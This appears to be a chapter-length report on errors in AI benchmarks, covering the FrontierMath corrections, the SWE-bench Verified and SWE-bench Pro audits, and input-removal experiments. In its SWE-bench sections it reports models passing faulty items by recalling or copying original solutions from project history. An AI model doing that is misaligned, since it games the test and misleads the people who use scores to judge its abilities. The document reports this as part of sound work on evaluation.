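Even a careful reviewer can miss an error in a problem that takes an expert days to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation, developed FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians and funding from OpenAI. The problems are original and unpublished, and at launch no model solved more than 2% of them. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) wrote in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem. Second reviewers then rechecked a random subsample and found that about 1 in 20 of those problems needed correction.

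Estimates of the error rate stayed low for some time. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be safe. On that assumption, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably too hard for the models of the time.

In May 2026 a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* gave a very different figure. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then went through them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), dated June 12, lists the outcome:

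| Part of the benchmark | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

If the problems rechecked in 2024 were as flawed as the later set, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight. This comparison is rough, because the set changed in between and some of the 2026 corrections may have been minor. Still, a mathematician who would need days to solve a problem will probably check whether the author's solution looks plausible instead of solving the problem. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems, which gave reviewers a second answer to compare with the key.

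The errors also change the estimate of how many sound problems were still unsolved. Epoch AI assumed a 10% error rate at a time when models had together solved 57% of the problems, which left about a third sound and unsolved. If a third of the problems had fatal errors and no model could pass those, only about a tenth were sound and unsolved. Many of the problems that seemed too hard for the models may therefore have been faulty.

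An earlier, smaller repair shows how corrections can favour some models over others. Tier 4 had 48 private problems, so each was worth about 2 percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the team found a faulty grader on one of them. Five model configurations, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, had solved that problem but received no credit. A second problem was misstated, so Epoch AI corrected it and gave it again, but only to the models that had scored over 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore gained about 4 points from the two repairs, while models from other companies gained nothing.

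The June revision altered 135 problems and removed 12, so its effect is harder to express as a single change. Version 2 is a different test, and a model that scores higher on it than on version 1 hasn't necessarily improved. Ranking models requires scores from the same version.

### Models as auditors

The FrontierMath review and Yue and Vance's work both relied on models to find suspicious items. This costs far less than paying experts to read every item, especially when item-level results already exist. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) shows that three models' old answers to MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images, are enough to produce a shortlist for human reviewers at almost no extra cost. The shortlist would contain the 134 questions (8.9%) on which every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option and the answer key listed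 a different one.

Agreement among models on an answer that differs from the key only gives a shortlist of questions to recheck, because models share mistakes. Among three models tested on MMStar, any two that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with about 27% if their errors were unrelated. Part of this overlap may come from wrong keys, because two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake when the key is wrong.

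Agreement is good evidence against an answer key when the models are clearly strong enough to answer the question, but much weaker evidence at the limit of their ability, where auditors most need help. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each medical question. When all eight agreed, their answer differed from the key 13.4% of the time on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and 79% of the time on MedXpertQA, which is much harder. Most of those disagreements probably arose because the questions exceeded the models' knowledge, not because the key was wrong. Yue and Vance, by contrast, used twelve models from three companies and questions that were fairly easy by the standards of 2026.

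*Unanimously Wrong* also tested a way to tell the two situations apart, which was to retrieve evidence against the unanimous answer and ask again. Answers changed in 14% to 26.5% of cases where the key marked them wrong, but in only 3% to 5.5% of cases where it marked them right. An answer that doesn't change is therefore somewhat more credible, though most of those marked wrong didn't change either.

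Another approach is to have one model examine each item directly. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, to judge the keys of 612 medical questions after twelve models had answered them. The selection combined three groups:

- 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed
- 107 that all twelve models missed
- 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve solved

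The researchers shuffled the groups together and hid the models' answers. The auditor had to choose its own answer before rating the key. It flagged 136 questions, and a second check confirmed 125 of the flags.

The 125 flagged questions included at least 59 of the 107 that every model missed (55% or more), 13% of those on which the leading models disagreed, and at most six of the 60 that every model solved. The filtering argument predicts this pattern. But the auditor called the key plainly wrong or out of date for only 6 of the 60 flagged questions on which the leading models disagreed. The rest were flagged as ambiguous or as having a second answer that was just as defensible, and two doctors might well disagree about those. The flags are suggestions for clinicians to review. For 45 of the 59 flagged questions that every model missed, the auditor gave the same answer as most of the twelve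 models, which could mean that the key was wrong or that the auditor shared their mistake.

Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The twelve models stayed in the same order, except that two DeepSeek models previously tied at 86.8% ended up 0.3 points apart. Comparisons across many models can help determine whether a stable order makes the original scores good enough.

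### Auditing only the failures

Many auditors begin with the items that models fail, as OpenAI did with a coding benchmark. This is efficient because flaws are more common among those items. But it can reveal only false fails, where a correct answer was marked wrong. To find false passes, auditors also have to check the items that models passed.

In the earlier example of a faulty grader, 6 false fails and 8 false passes turned a true 60% into a score of 62%. An auditor who reviews only the 38 failures will find the 6 right answers and restore them, which raises the score to 68%, further from the true 60%. An auditor who also reviewed the 62 passes would find the 8 wrong answers and correct the score to 60%.

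When scores rise after an audit of failures, the old scores may have been too low, but nobody can tell by how much without also checking the passes. The increase in *From Small to Large* arose partly in this way, since most of the questions removed were ones that many or all of the models had missed. Its random sample of 60 solved questions is a useful safeguard that few audits starting from failures include.

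Searching for questions on which every model disagrees with the key can miss the same kind of error. If every model has memorised the answer 11 to the soda problem, they all agree with the key, and the question is never shortlisted.

### A correct key can still miss the construct

A question can be flawed even when it is clear and its answer key is right. Gema and colleagues found that MMLU's Professional Law and accounting questions assume American law and practice without saying so, and they describe this kind of missing context as especially hard to catch. The keys may all be correct for the United States, but a model that knows the law well is marked wrong if it applies another country's rules. The questions therefore partly test whether the model guesses the intended country.

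The problem is more serious for constructs such as bias. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks of stereotyping, which consist of paired sentences that differ in a detail such as the social group they mention. In some, the score depends on how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to its partner. The paper found that the benchmarks often left unclear what they were measuring, and relied on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is and how a pair of sentences would reveal it.

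Suppose a benchmark pairs a sentence claiming that people from a coastal country love fish with one making the same claim about a landlocked country. A model may well assign the first a higher probability, and the label "stereotype" may be accurate. But the difference could simply reflect what people in the two countries eat, and it isn't obvious that it harms anyone. If one of the sentences were also ungrammatical, the model might assign the other a higher probability for that reason alone. An auditor who checked only the labels would miss both problems.

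An audit of a stereotype benchmark has to start with an explicit definition of a stereotype, of the kind that Hanna Wallach, one of the co-authors, later urged AI researchers to write. Unlike the soda problem, which anyone who can subtract can correct, the stereotype pairs will divide reviewers who define stereotypes differently, however carefully they read them, and they will disagree about which pairs to keep.

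## Case history: SWE-bench and its two replacements

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks, graded by software tests, that AI developers have used since 2023 to compare coding agents. Two teams built cleaner versions with help from expert reviewers, but later audits found serious faults in both.

### How a repaired bug becomes an item

Programmers on the code-sharing website GitHub keep each project's code and its history in a repository. Anyone can open an issue, which is a bug report or a feature request. Someone then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and often includes tests, which are short programs that check whether the new code behaves as intended. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it into the repository.

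Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 popular Python projects. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change, and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 items.

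For each item, an AI system gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair. It must write a patch, a set of edits to the code. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the system never sees. Tests in the first group failed before the original repair and passed after it, so they should show whether the patch fixes the problem. Tests in the second group passed both before and after the repair, and show whether the patch has broken anything else. The system solves the item only if every test passes. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the items.

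Jimenez and colleagues saw it as an advantage that a system could find a solution different from the original. But the programmer who wrote the tests only needed to check the original solution, and could test for details that weren't in the issue.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI ran into this problem when it began using SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. In one item, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores a setting called "copy". A test hidden from the AI system passes only if the repaired function issues a warning with one exact wording. The programmers had settled on that wording while discussing the pull request, and the AI system doesn't see that discussion either.

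OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company, working with SWE-bench's creators, had 93 software developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen items. Three developers independently rated each item from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped an item if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either scale. Developers flagged the tests of 61.1% of the items and the descriptions of 38.3%. In all, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the items, which left about 540, and released 500 of those as SWE-bench Verified on August 13, 2024.

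The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise is explained by the new set containing more easy items. But scores also rose among items of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed items that hardly anyone could solve.

SWE-bench Verified scores soon became standard in announcements of new models. Brand and Denain (2025) pointed out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, that an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the repairs in under an hour and that nearly half came from one project, the web framework Django. The scores were therefore much better evidence about small repairs in well-known Python projects than about software engineering in general.

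Brand and Denain also estimated the share of flawed items. They checked 40 of the 85 items that five leading systems had all failed, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be flawed, or 6% of the benchmark. If items that only one or two of the systems had solved were flawed just as often, the total would be 10%. Brand and Denain settled on 5–10%, which they called relatively low.

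### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. The models might have been reaching the limits of their ability, or the remaining items might have been faulty.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) reported an audit of the 138 items that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the items. According to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with two of the OpenAI staff involved, 49 items had tests that were too narrow because they required one way of writing the solution, 26 had tests that were too wide because they checked for features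 missing from the description, and 7 had other faults.

A narrow test can reject a correct solution, as in an item from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asks for pylint's diagrams to show a value's type, such as "String", when a programmer has declared it. The original repair added a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the hidden test file begins by importing the function. If a system gives its function another name, or solves the problem without a separate function, the import fails before the tests can check the diagrams.

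The tests for an item from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, are too wide. The item's description reports that a function for solving a certain kind of equation misses one solution, zero. The original pull request fixed that problem and two others, and its tests cover all three. A system can therefore fix the reported problem and still fail because of the other two, which the description doesn't mention.

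### The score ceiling

Of the 138 items, 59.4% is 82, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A system that solved every other item but failed all of these would score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The best system was within three points of this ceiling. SWE-bench's original creators had put the ceiling at 87–95%, according to Latent Space.

The 16.4% is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 items that o3 solved reliably. It is still well above Brand and Denain's 5–10%, though both teams suspected about the same number of items. OpenAI suspected 138, and Brand and Denain must have suspected about 143 if the 35% they judged flawed made up 10% of the benchmark. Most of the gap therefore comes from the share of suspect items judged flawed, which was 59% for OpenAI and 35% for Brand and Denain. Brand and Denain had checked only 40 items, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance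 alone, even in a sample of that size. The six engineers and second team in OpenAI's audit probably noticed faults that the smaller review had missed.

The ceiling applies only to systems that fail the flawed items, and some systems passed them. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. This makes high scores hard to interpret. A score of 80.9% corresponds to about 404 items. The system solved 97% of the 418 items without a known flaw if all 404 were among them, but only 89% if 31 of the 404 were flawed.

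An Anthropic model later scored 93.9%, about ten points above the ceiling, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 flawed items. It may have memorized the original fixes or guessed the details the tests required. Some items may also have been less flawed than the engineers thought. We can't tell from the total score which of these explanations are correct.

### How contamination showed itself

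OpenAI had warned when it released SWE-bench Verified that models had probably seen its items in training, since every item came from public code. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) cite an estimate that 10.6% of the benchmark overlapped with the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model. But an overlap doesn't show that a model remembers a solution, or that remembering it changed the result.

One of the 31 items provides unusually direct evidence that GPT-5.2 recalled a requirement missing from the task description. The tests require a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django might have added such a setting around version 4.1 and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

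OpenAI then looked for similar knowledge in other companies' models. For each item, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the original repair. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions didn't reveal too much. All three models could reproduce details of some repairs. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced most of one description and its repair when given only the item's ID.

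OpenAI published examples from this experiment but did not count how many items each model remembered, so nobody can use the experiment to correct the scores. The experiment also shows only that the models remembered items, whereas the Django item shows a model using what it remembered.

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the claim that public data invalidate the benchmark. He argues that scores would not have started near 0% if models had memorised the answers (Press, 2026). The 2023 results support this for the models of the time. When told which files to edit, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the issues from before 2023 and 4.23% of the later ones, so it had little advantage on the older issues. The argument is much weaker for models trained after the benchmark became famous, and it doesn't explain how GPT-5.2 knew about `edit_only`.

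Contamination and narrow tests also make each other worse. A capable system can pass tests that accept any working solution, even if it has never seen the original one. But if the tests accept only a function called `get_annotation`, a system that has memorized the name has a large advantage over an equally capable one that hasn't.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that others also stop and use SWE-bench Pro instead, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 items, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories in several programming languages.

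They had tried to avoid the known weaknesses of its predecessor. They left out trivial repairs, and the original solutions changed 107 lines of code on average. To reduce contamination, they used private code from startups and public code whose licences they expected to keep AI companies from training on it. Staff added a list of requirements to each description and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests would look for. Including those names would have solved the problem with the pylint item. Reviewers also removed tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the description.

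SWE-bench Pro was difficult at first. GPT-5 led with 23.3%, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. In the Latent Space interview, Olivia Watkins of OpenAI gave this difficulty as the first reason for switching to the benchmark. She also cited its greater variety of tasks and lack of serious contamination. OpenAI's questioning experiment had not produced any complete repairs from SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI had not yet audited the tests. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

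The day after OpenAI's announcement, an independent researcher published an audit of 100 random items from SWE-bench Pro, done with Claude's help, and called the benchmark much worse than SWE-bench Verified. The most common fault was that tests barely checked the requested feature, the opposite of the fault OpenAI had stressed. The task in one item is to let people register on a website with an invitation but no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address. Another item's tests require a mistake from the original code, in which an "is not one of" rule behaved like "is one of".

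A different weakness led the testing company Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied the solution from a project's history instead of working it out. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another benchmark, DeepSWE, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

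### The July audit and what 80.3% implies

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, a date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The reason was a second audit, which the company describes in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public items. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

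- AI agents investigated each item several times, with access to the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken items, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers judged each item. They found 249 broken items, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarised the result as about 30%. In one broken item, the description specifies a single space in a piece of text, but the hidden test requires two. The two reviews agreed more closely on whether an item was broken than on what was wrong with it. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

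By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the items are broken, a system that solves every sound item gets 70% from them, so at least 10 of its 80 points must come from broken ones. The two reviews give a range for this minimum:

| Review | Broken items | Sound items | Items passed at 80.3% | Least number of broken items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 531 | 587 | 56 |
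| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 587 | 105 |

Weak tests could account for many of these passes, because an incomplete solution can pass them, but too few items had weak tests as their main fault to explain all the passes. The engineers' 9.4% is about 69 items, so at least 36 of the 105 passes came on items with some other main fault, such as a requirement missing from the description. By the agents' count, at least 26 of 56 passes did. Systems may have guessed the missing detail, remembered it or copied the solution. Reviewers may also have called some items broken that a good programmer could solve.

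Much of the rise from 23.3% could have come from systems getting better at passing faulty items, and we can't tell how much from the total score. These results don't show that the best system was worse than its score, since faulty items may also have lowered that score, and the system may have failed some of the sound ones.

### The makers' reply

Scale AI responded in October, together with the AI company Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, accept that the benchmark had serious faults. They reviewed all 731 items, repaired 391 and removed 89, which left 642. The table counts each item once, under the fault its main repair addressed.

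| Fault | Usual effect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description doesn't state | Good work fails | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | Good work fails | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
| Description gives away the solution or the tests | Item is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Fault in the grading software or its setup | Good work fails | 228 | 19 |
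| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 items, or 66%, is more than twice OpenAI's 30%, but over half of the 480 had faults only in the grading setup. Many of the repairs to that setup were technical, such as running only the relevant tests so that the computer didn't run out of memory. The first four rows, which cover faults in the descriptions and tests, add up to 212 items, or 29%. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams sorted faults differently.

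When a description left something out, the engineers added the missing detail and didn't change the test. They then gave the new description to a second engineer who had seen neither the original item nor its solution, and accepted the repair only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. In one item, the code has to report a Mac application's name when it can't read the name directly. According to the description, it should use the name of the application's folder, "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". No system had solved the item before the repair. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems they tried solved it.

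Copying was also a large problem. One leading model with internet access reproduced the original solution word for word on 351 of the items it passed. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, it still passed only 237 of those items. The new version cuts off the internet while a system works and grades each patch on a fresh copy of the project, so changes made elsewhere don't count. These measures can't prevent a model from remembering a solution it saw in training.

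The best system, Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4% of the revised items, all but four. The audits had left open whether the remaining items could all be solved, and each one is now solved by at least one system. The best models have saturated the repaired benchmark, but Dan and colleagues consider it useful for comparing weaker or cheaper systems, which score as low as 87.2%. They also offer 51 harder items, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

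### Checking every item in both benchmarks

OpenAI's February audit covered only items that a model often failed, and its July reviewers looked only at items that a filter had flagged. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked every item in both benchmarks for tests that are too strict. One model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI read each item's description and tests and judged whether some reasonable, correct solution would fail. An item was flagged only if both models judged that one would.

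On items that people had already assessed, the pair flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 117 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged items and 88% of the rest.

Flagged items might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also tested the claim by running code. They had a model loosen the tests of the flagged items, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the repair itself, and 61% passed. Some of these may still be wrong, since looser tests accept more patches. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The extra passes would add a median of 45 items, or 9 percentage points, to a submission's score, which they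 treat as an upper limit on how much strict tests had lowered it.

Weak tests, by contrast, inflate scores. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed the original tests. The figures for flagged and unflagged items imply an average score of about 75%, so stricter tests would lower it by roughly 15 points, while looser ones would raise it by at most 9. The two errors partly cancel, as in the earlier example of the faulty grader. Even a patch that passes sound tests may not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

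### Why expert reviewers missed the flaws twice

Under OpenAI's three-reviewer rule for SWE-bench Verified, one reviewer's objection could remove an item, but a flawed item still got through if all three overlooked the fault. Suppose 700 of the 1,699 items were flawed and each reviewer had an even chance of noticing the fault. One in eight flawed items, or about 88, would get past all three, and about 81 of them would end up in the final 500. OpenAI later found 82. The starting numbers are invented, but the example shows that even a review that discards two thirds of the items can leave this many flaws if each reviewer is only moderately good at spotting them.

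Narrow tests were hard to spot because a narrow test looks reasonable beside the solution it was written for. To notice the problem, a reviewer has to imagine another correct solution, in a project they may not know well. Watkins told Latent Space that flaws are much easier to find by comparing the tests with a strong agent's best attempt than by thinking about the problem in the abstract. In 2024 reviewers had few strong attempts to use, since the best systems solved about a third of the items.

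The requirements added in SWE-bench Pro were meant to close the gap between description and tests, but the people who wrote them worked from the original solution and the tests. Someone who already knows the answer easily overlooks what a newcomer needs to be told. Dan and colleagues' blind check addresses this problem because an engineer who has only the description can't fill its gaps from memory of the solution.

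Even so, single reviews kept missing problems. Dan and colleagues first had a model compare each description with its tests, and a human auditor checked the results. They then had models examine agents' failed attempts, which turned up 39 suspicious items that the first audit had missed. They repaired 119 items by stating a missing requirement. These audits had found the faults in 25 of them, which the engineers had confirmed, and the other 94 came from a final review of the whole set.

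Both benchmarks also inherited issues and tests that, as OpenAI points out, programmers wrote for colleagues who could ask questions and discuss the details. Reviewers could not fix this problem by reading more carefully. In its July report, OpenAI therefore called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch, and it named no replacement for SWE-bench Pro.

### What developers report now

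No single successor has taken over. Dan and colleagues wrote in October that developers still widely report SWE-bench Pro scores when they release models. SWE-bench's creators have moved on to other kinds of task. In May 2026 they released ProgramBench, which they say requires models to build useful programs from scratch. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the old estimate of 5–10%.

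Researchers also still use both benchmarks in experiments. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) tests its method on 60 items from SWE-bench Pro and 50 from SWE-bench Verified. At the rate Aggarwal and Hu found, about 12 of the 50 Verified items would have over-strict tests, and each item is worth two percentage points of the score on that subset.

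## Experiments on the test: missing inputs, changed inputs and agents that do nothing

Experts who read an item can judge whether its question and answer key are sound, but they can't tell how a system will arrive at its answer. Researchers can learn more about how it does so by changing the test and running it again. The score should change if they remove or alter something that should matter, such as the X-ray in a question about an X-ray, and stay about the same if they alter something that shouldn't, such as the order of the answer options. When the score doesn't behave this way, systems can pass or fail items for reasons that have little to do with the construct.

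### Answering without the premise

The best-known early experiments of this kind concern natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. To build SNLI, a widely used benchmark from 2015, researchers showed image captions to paid workers, who wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption.

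Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It scored 67.0%, although without the premise it should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time.

The workers had revealed the answers through their wording. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock. For the true hypothesis, the worker made the caption vaguer, writing that there were at least three people. For the possible one, the worker added that she was selling the sticks to provide for her family. The false one contains the word "not". Across the benchmark, "nobody" and "sleeping" were signs of a false hypothesis, and so was "cat", probably because many captions were about dogs.

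Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten benchmarks. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On one of the six it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which read both sentences, had scored 80.6%. On the other four benchmarks it did no better than guessing the most common label, so the problem is common but avoidable. Having language models write the items doesn't avoid it. According to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4.

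### Reading the three numbers together

A score on incomplete items means little without the chance level and the score on complete items. The chance level is what a system gets by guessing or by always giving the most common answer, and it can be high. On one of the ten benchmarks that Poliak and colleagues tested, the most common answer is right 85.3% of the time, which makes the best system's 92.2% much less impressive.

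For SNLI, the chance level is 34.3%, the score without the premise is 67.0%, and the best of three full systems that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 86.5%. The three numbers can be combined into the share of the above-chance score that is available without the missing input:

share kept = (reduced − chance) / (full − chance) = (67.0 − 34.3) / (86.5 − 34.3) = 0.63

A share of 0 means no score above chance is possible without the input, and a share of 1 means the input adds nothing to the score. The share doesn't show how many items the full system solved by a shortcut, because a system that has the premise may well use it.

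Recent experiments remove images instead of premises. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on two benchmarks named after the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each item describes a patient, shows one or more medical images and offers several answers. The paper also identified 175 NEJM items that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment with four models and six benchmarks, including MicroVQA (microscope images), MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions) and MMMU-Pro (academic subjects). The last column of the table applies the formula to their results.

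| Items | Model | Chance | Without image | With image | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM, 743 items | GPT-5 | 20% | 67.6% | 80.9% | 78% |
| NEJM, 175 items that need the image | GPT-5 | 20% | 37.7% | 66.3% | 38% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 45% |

The items in the first row may still be sound, because a patient's history can be enough for a diagnosis. But the 80.9% is weak evidence that GPT-5 can read medical images. Its JAMA score is even weaker evidence, since it fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% without the images. The second row is more suspicious, because guessing would give about 35 right answers out of 175, and GPT-5 got 66 on items chosen because the text contains no clues. It may have remembered some of the cases, many of which are online, or found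 clues in the answer options.

Asadi and colleagues report that models kept 70–80% of their scores on average without images, but they divide the score without images by the full score and don't subtract chance. One of their benchmarks has only yes/no questions. A model that scores 68% on such questions with images and guesses at random without them would keep 74% by this measure. With chance subtracted, GPT-5.1 still kept about half of its score on the three benchmarks in the table, which is a lot for tests of visual understanding.

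### When a low score without the image is misleading

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 items without images, far below chance, because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, but it means the score doesn't show whether the items can be guessed. Refusals may also explain a reassuringly low score on Video-MME, a benchmark of four-option questions about videos. Its creators reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below 15% without the video, but *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) measured 41.4% for the same model.

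The wording of the instructions also affects the score. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on three benchmarks than when they left the image out without saying so. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess when they look for items that don't need the image, so they probably miss some.

A single run without the inputs can make a benchmark look worse than it is. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, tested GPT-6 Astra three times on each of its 522 tasks without the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times. With coin-flip guesses, about one in seven of the tasks passed at least once, or 10 of the 67, would be passed every time. The model was therefore mostly getting lucky on questions with two possible answers. In one, it had to say whether a seated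 musician could touch the director, a conductor-like figure, and it answered no, inventing a reason about distance.

The position of an option in a multiple-choice question can sometimes reveal whether it is correct. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the model Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a task whose fixed layout made this possible. On other tasks in the study, removing the images lowered scores by up to 60 points. An average over all the tasks would have hidden both results.

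### Removing the items that models can guess

One remedy is to drop every item that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this with three models, removing an item if any of the three got it right. This removed 77% of the items in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

These figures overstate the problem, because guesses are sometimes right. If three models guess independently on a question with five options, at least one is right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Discarding every question that at least one model got right would therefore remove about half of a flawless benchmark too.

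The scores on the remaining items also need to be interpreted with care. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on MicroVQA, which is below chance. The model had answered every remaining item wrongly without the image, so it was wrong again whenever it repeated its answer. The filter may also have raised the share of items with wrong answer keys, as happened when benchmark designers kept only questions that models failed. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures.

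On the MMMU-Pro items that remained after cleaning, the three models answered 67% to 73% correctly with images and none correctly without them, so they evidently do use images on many items. Before cleaning, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points. Afterwards it was one point behind, a gap of about 5 questions out of 428. The loss of the lead is notable, but the new order could easily be due to chance.

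Gururangan and colleagues had already found that filtering can also create new clues. Removing all false hypotheses that contain "no" leaves the word only in the other two groups, where it becomes a clue that the hypothesis isn't false. They suggested balancing such clues across the labels instead.

### Changing the options and the images

Gu and colleagues also made three changes to the items that needed an image. First they shuffled the answer options, which shouldn't affect the score. Without images, GPT-5 fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, and they took this as a sign that it relied on the position of the options. But the fall was 10 items out of 175. With images, GPT-5 rose by 8 items after the same shuffle, and they suggested that this could be chance. The fall is of similar size, so it could be chance too.

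The second experiment gives a clearer result. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options from other questions.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without image | GPT-5 with image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

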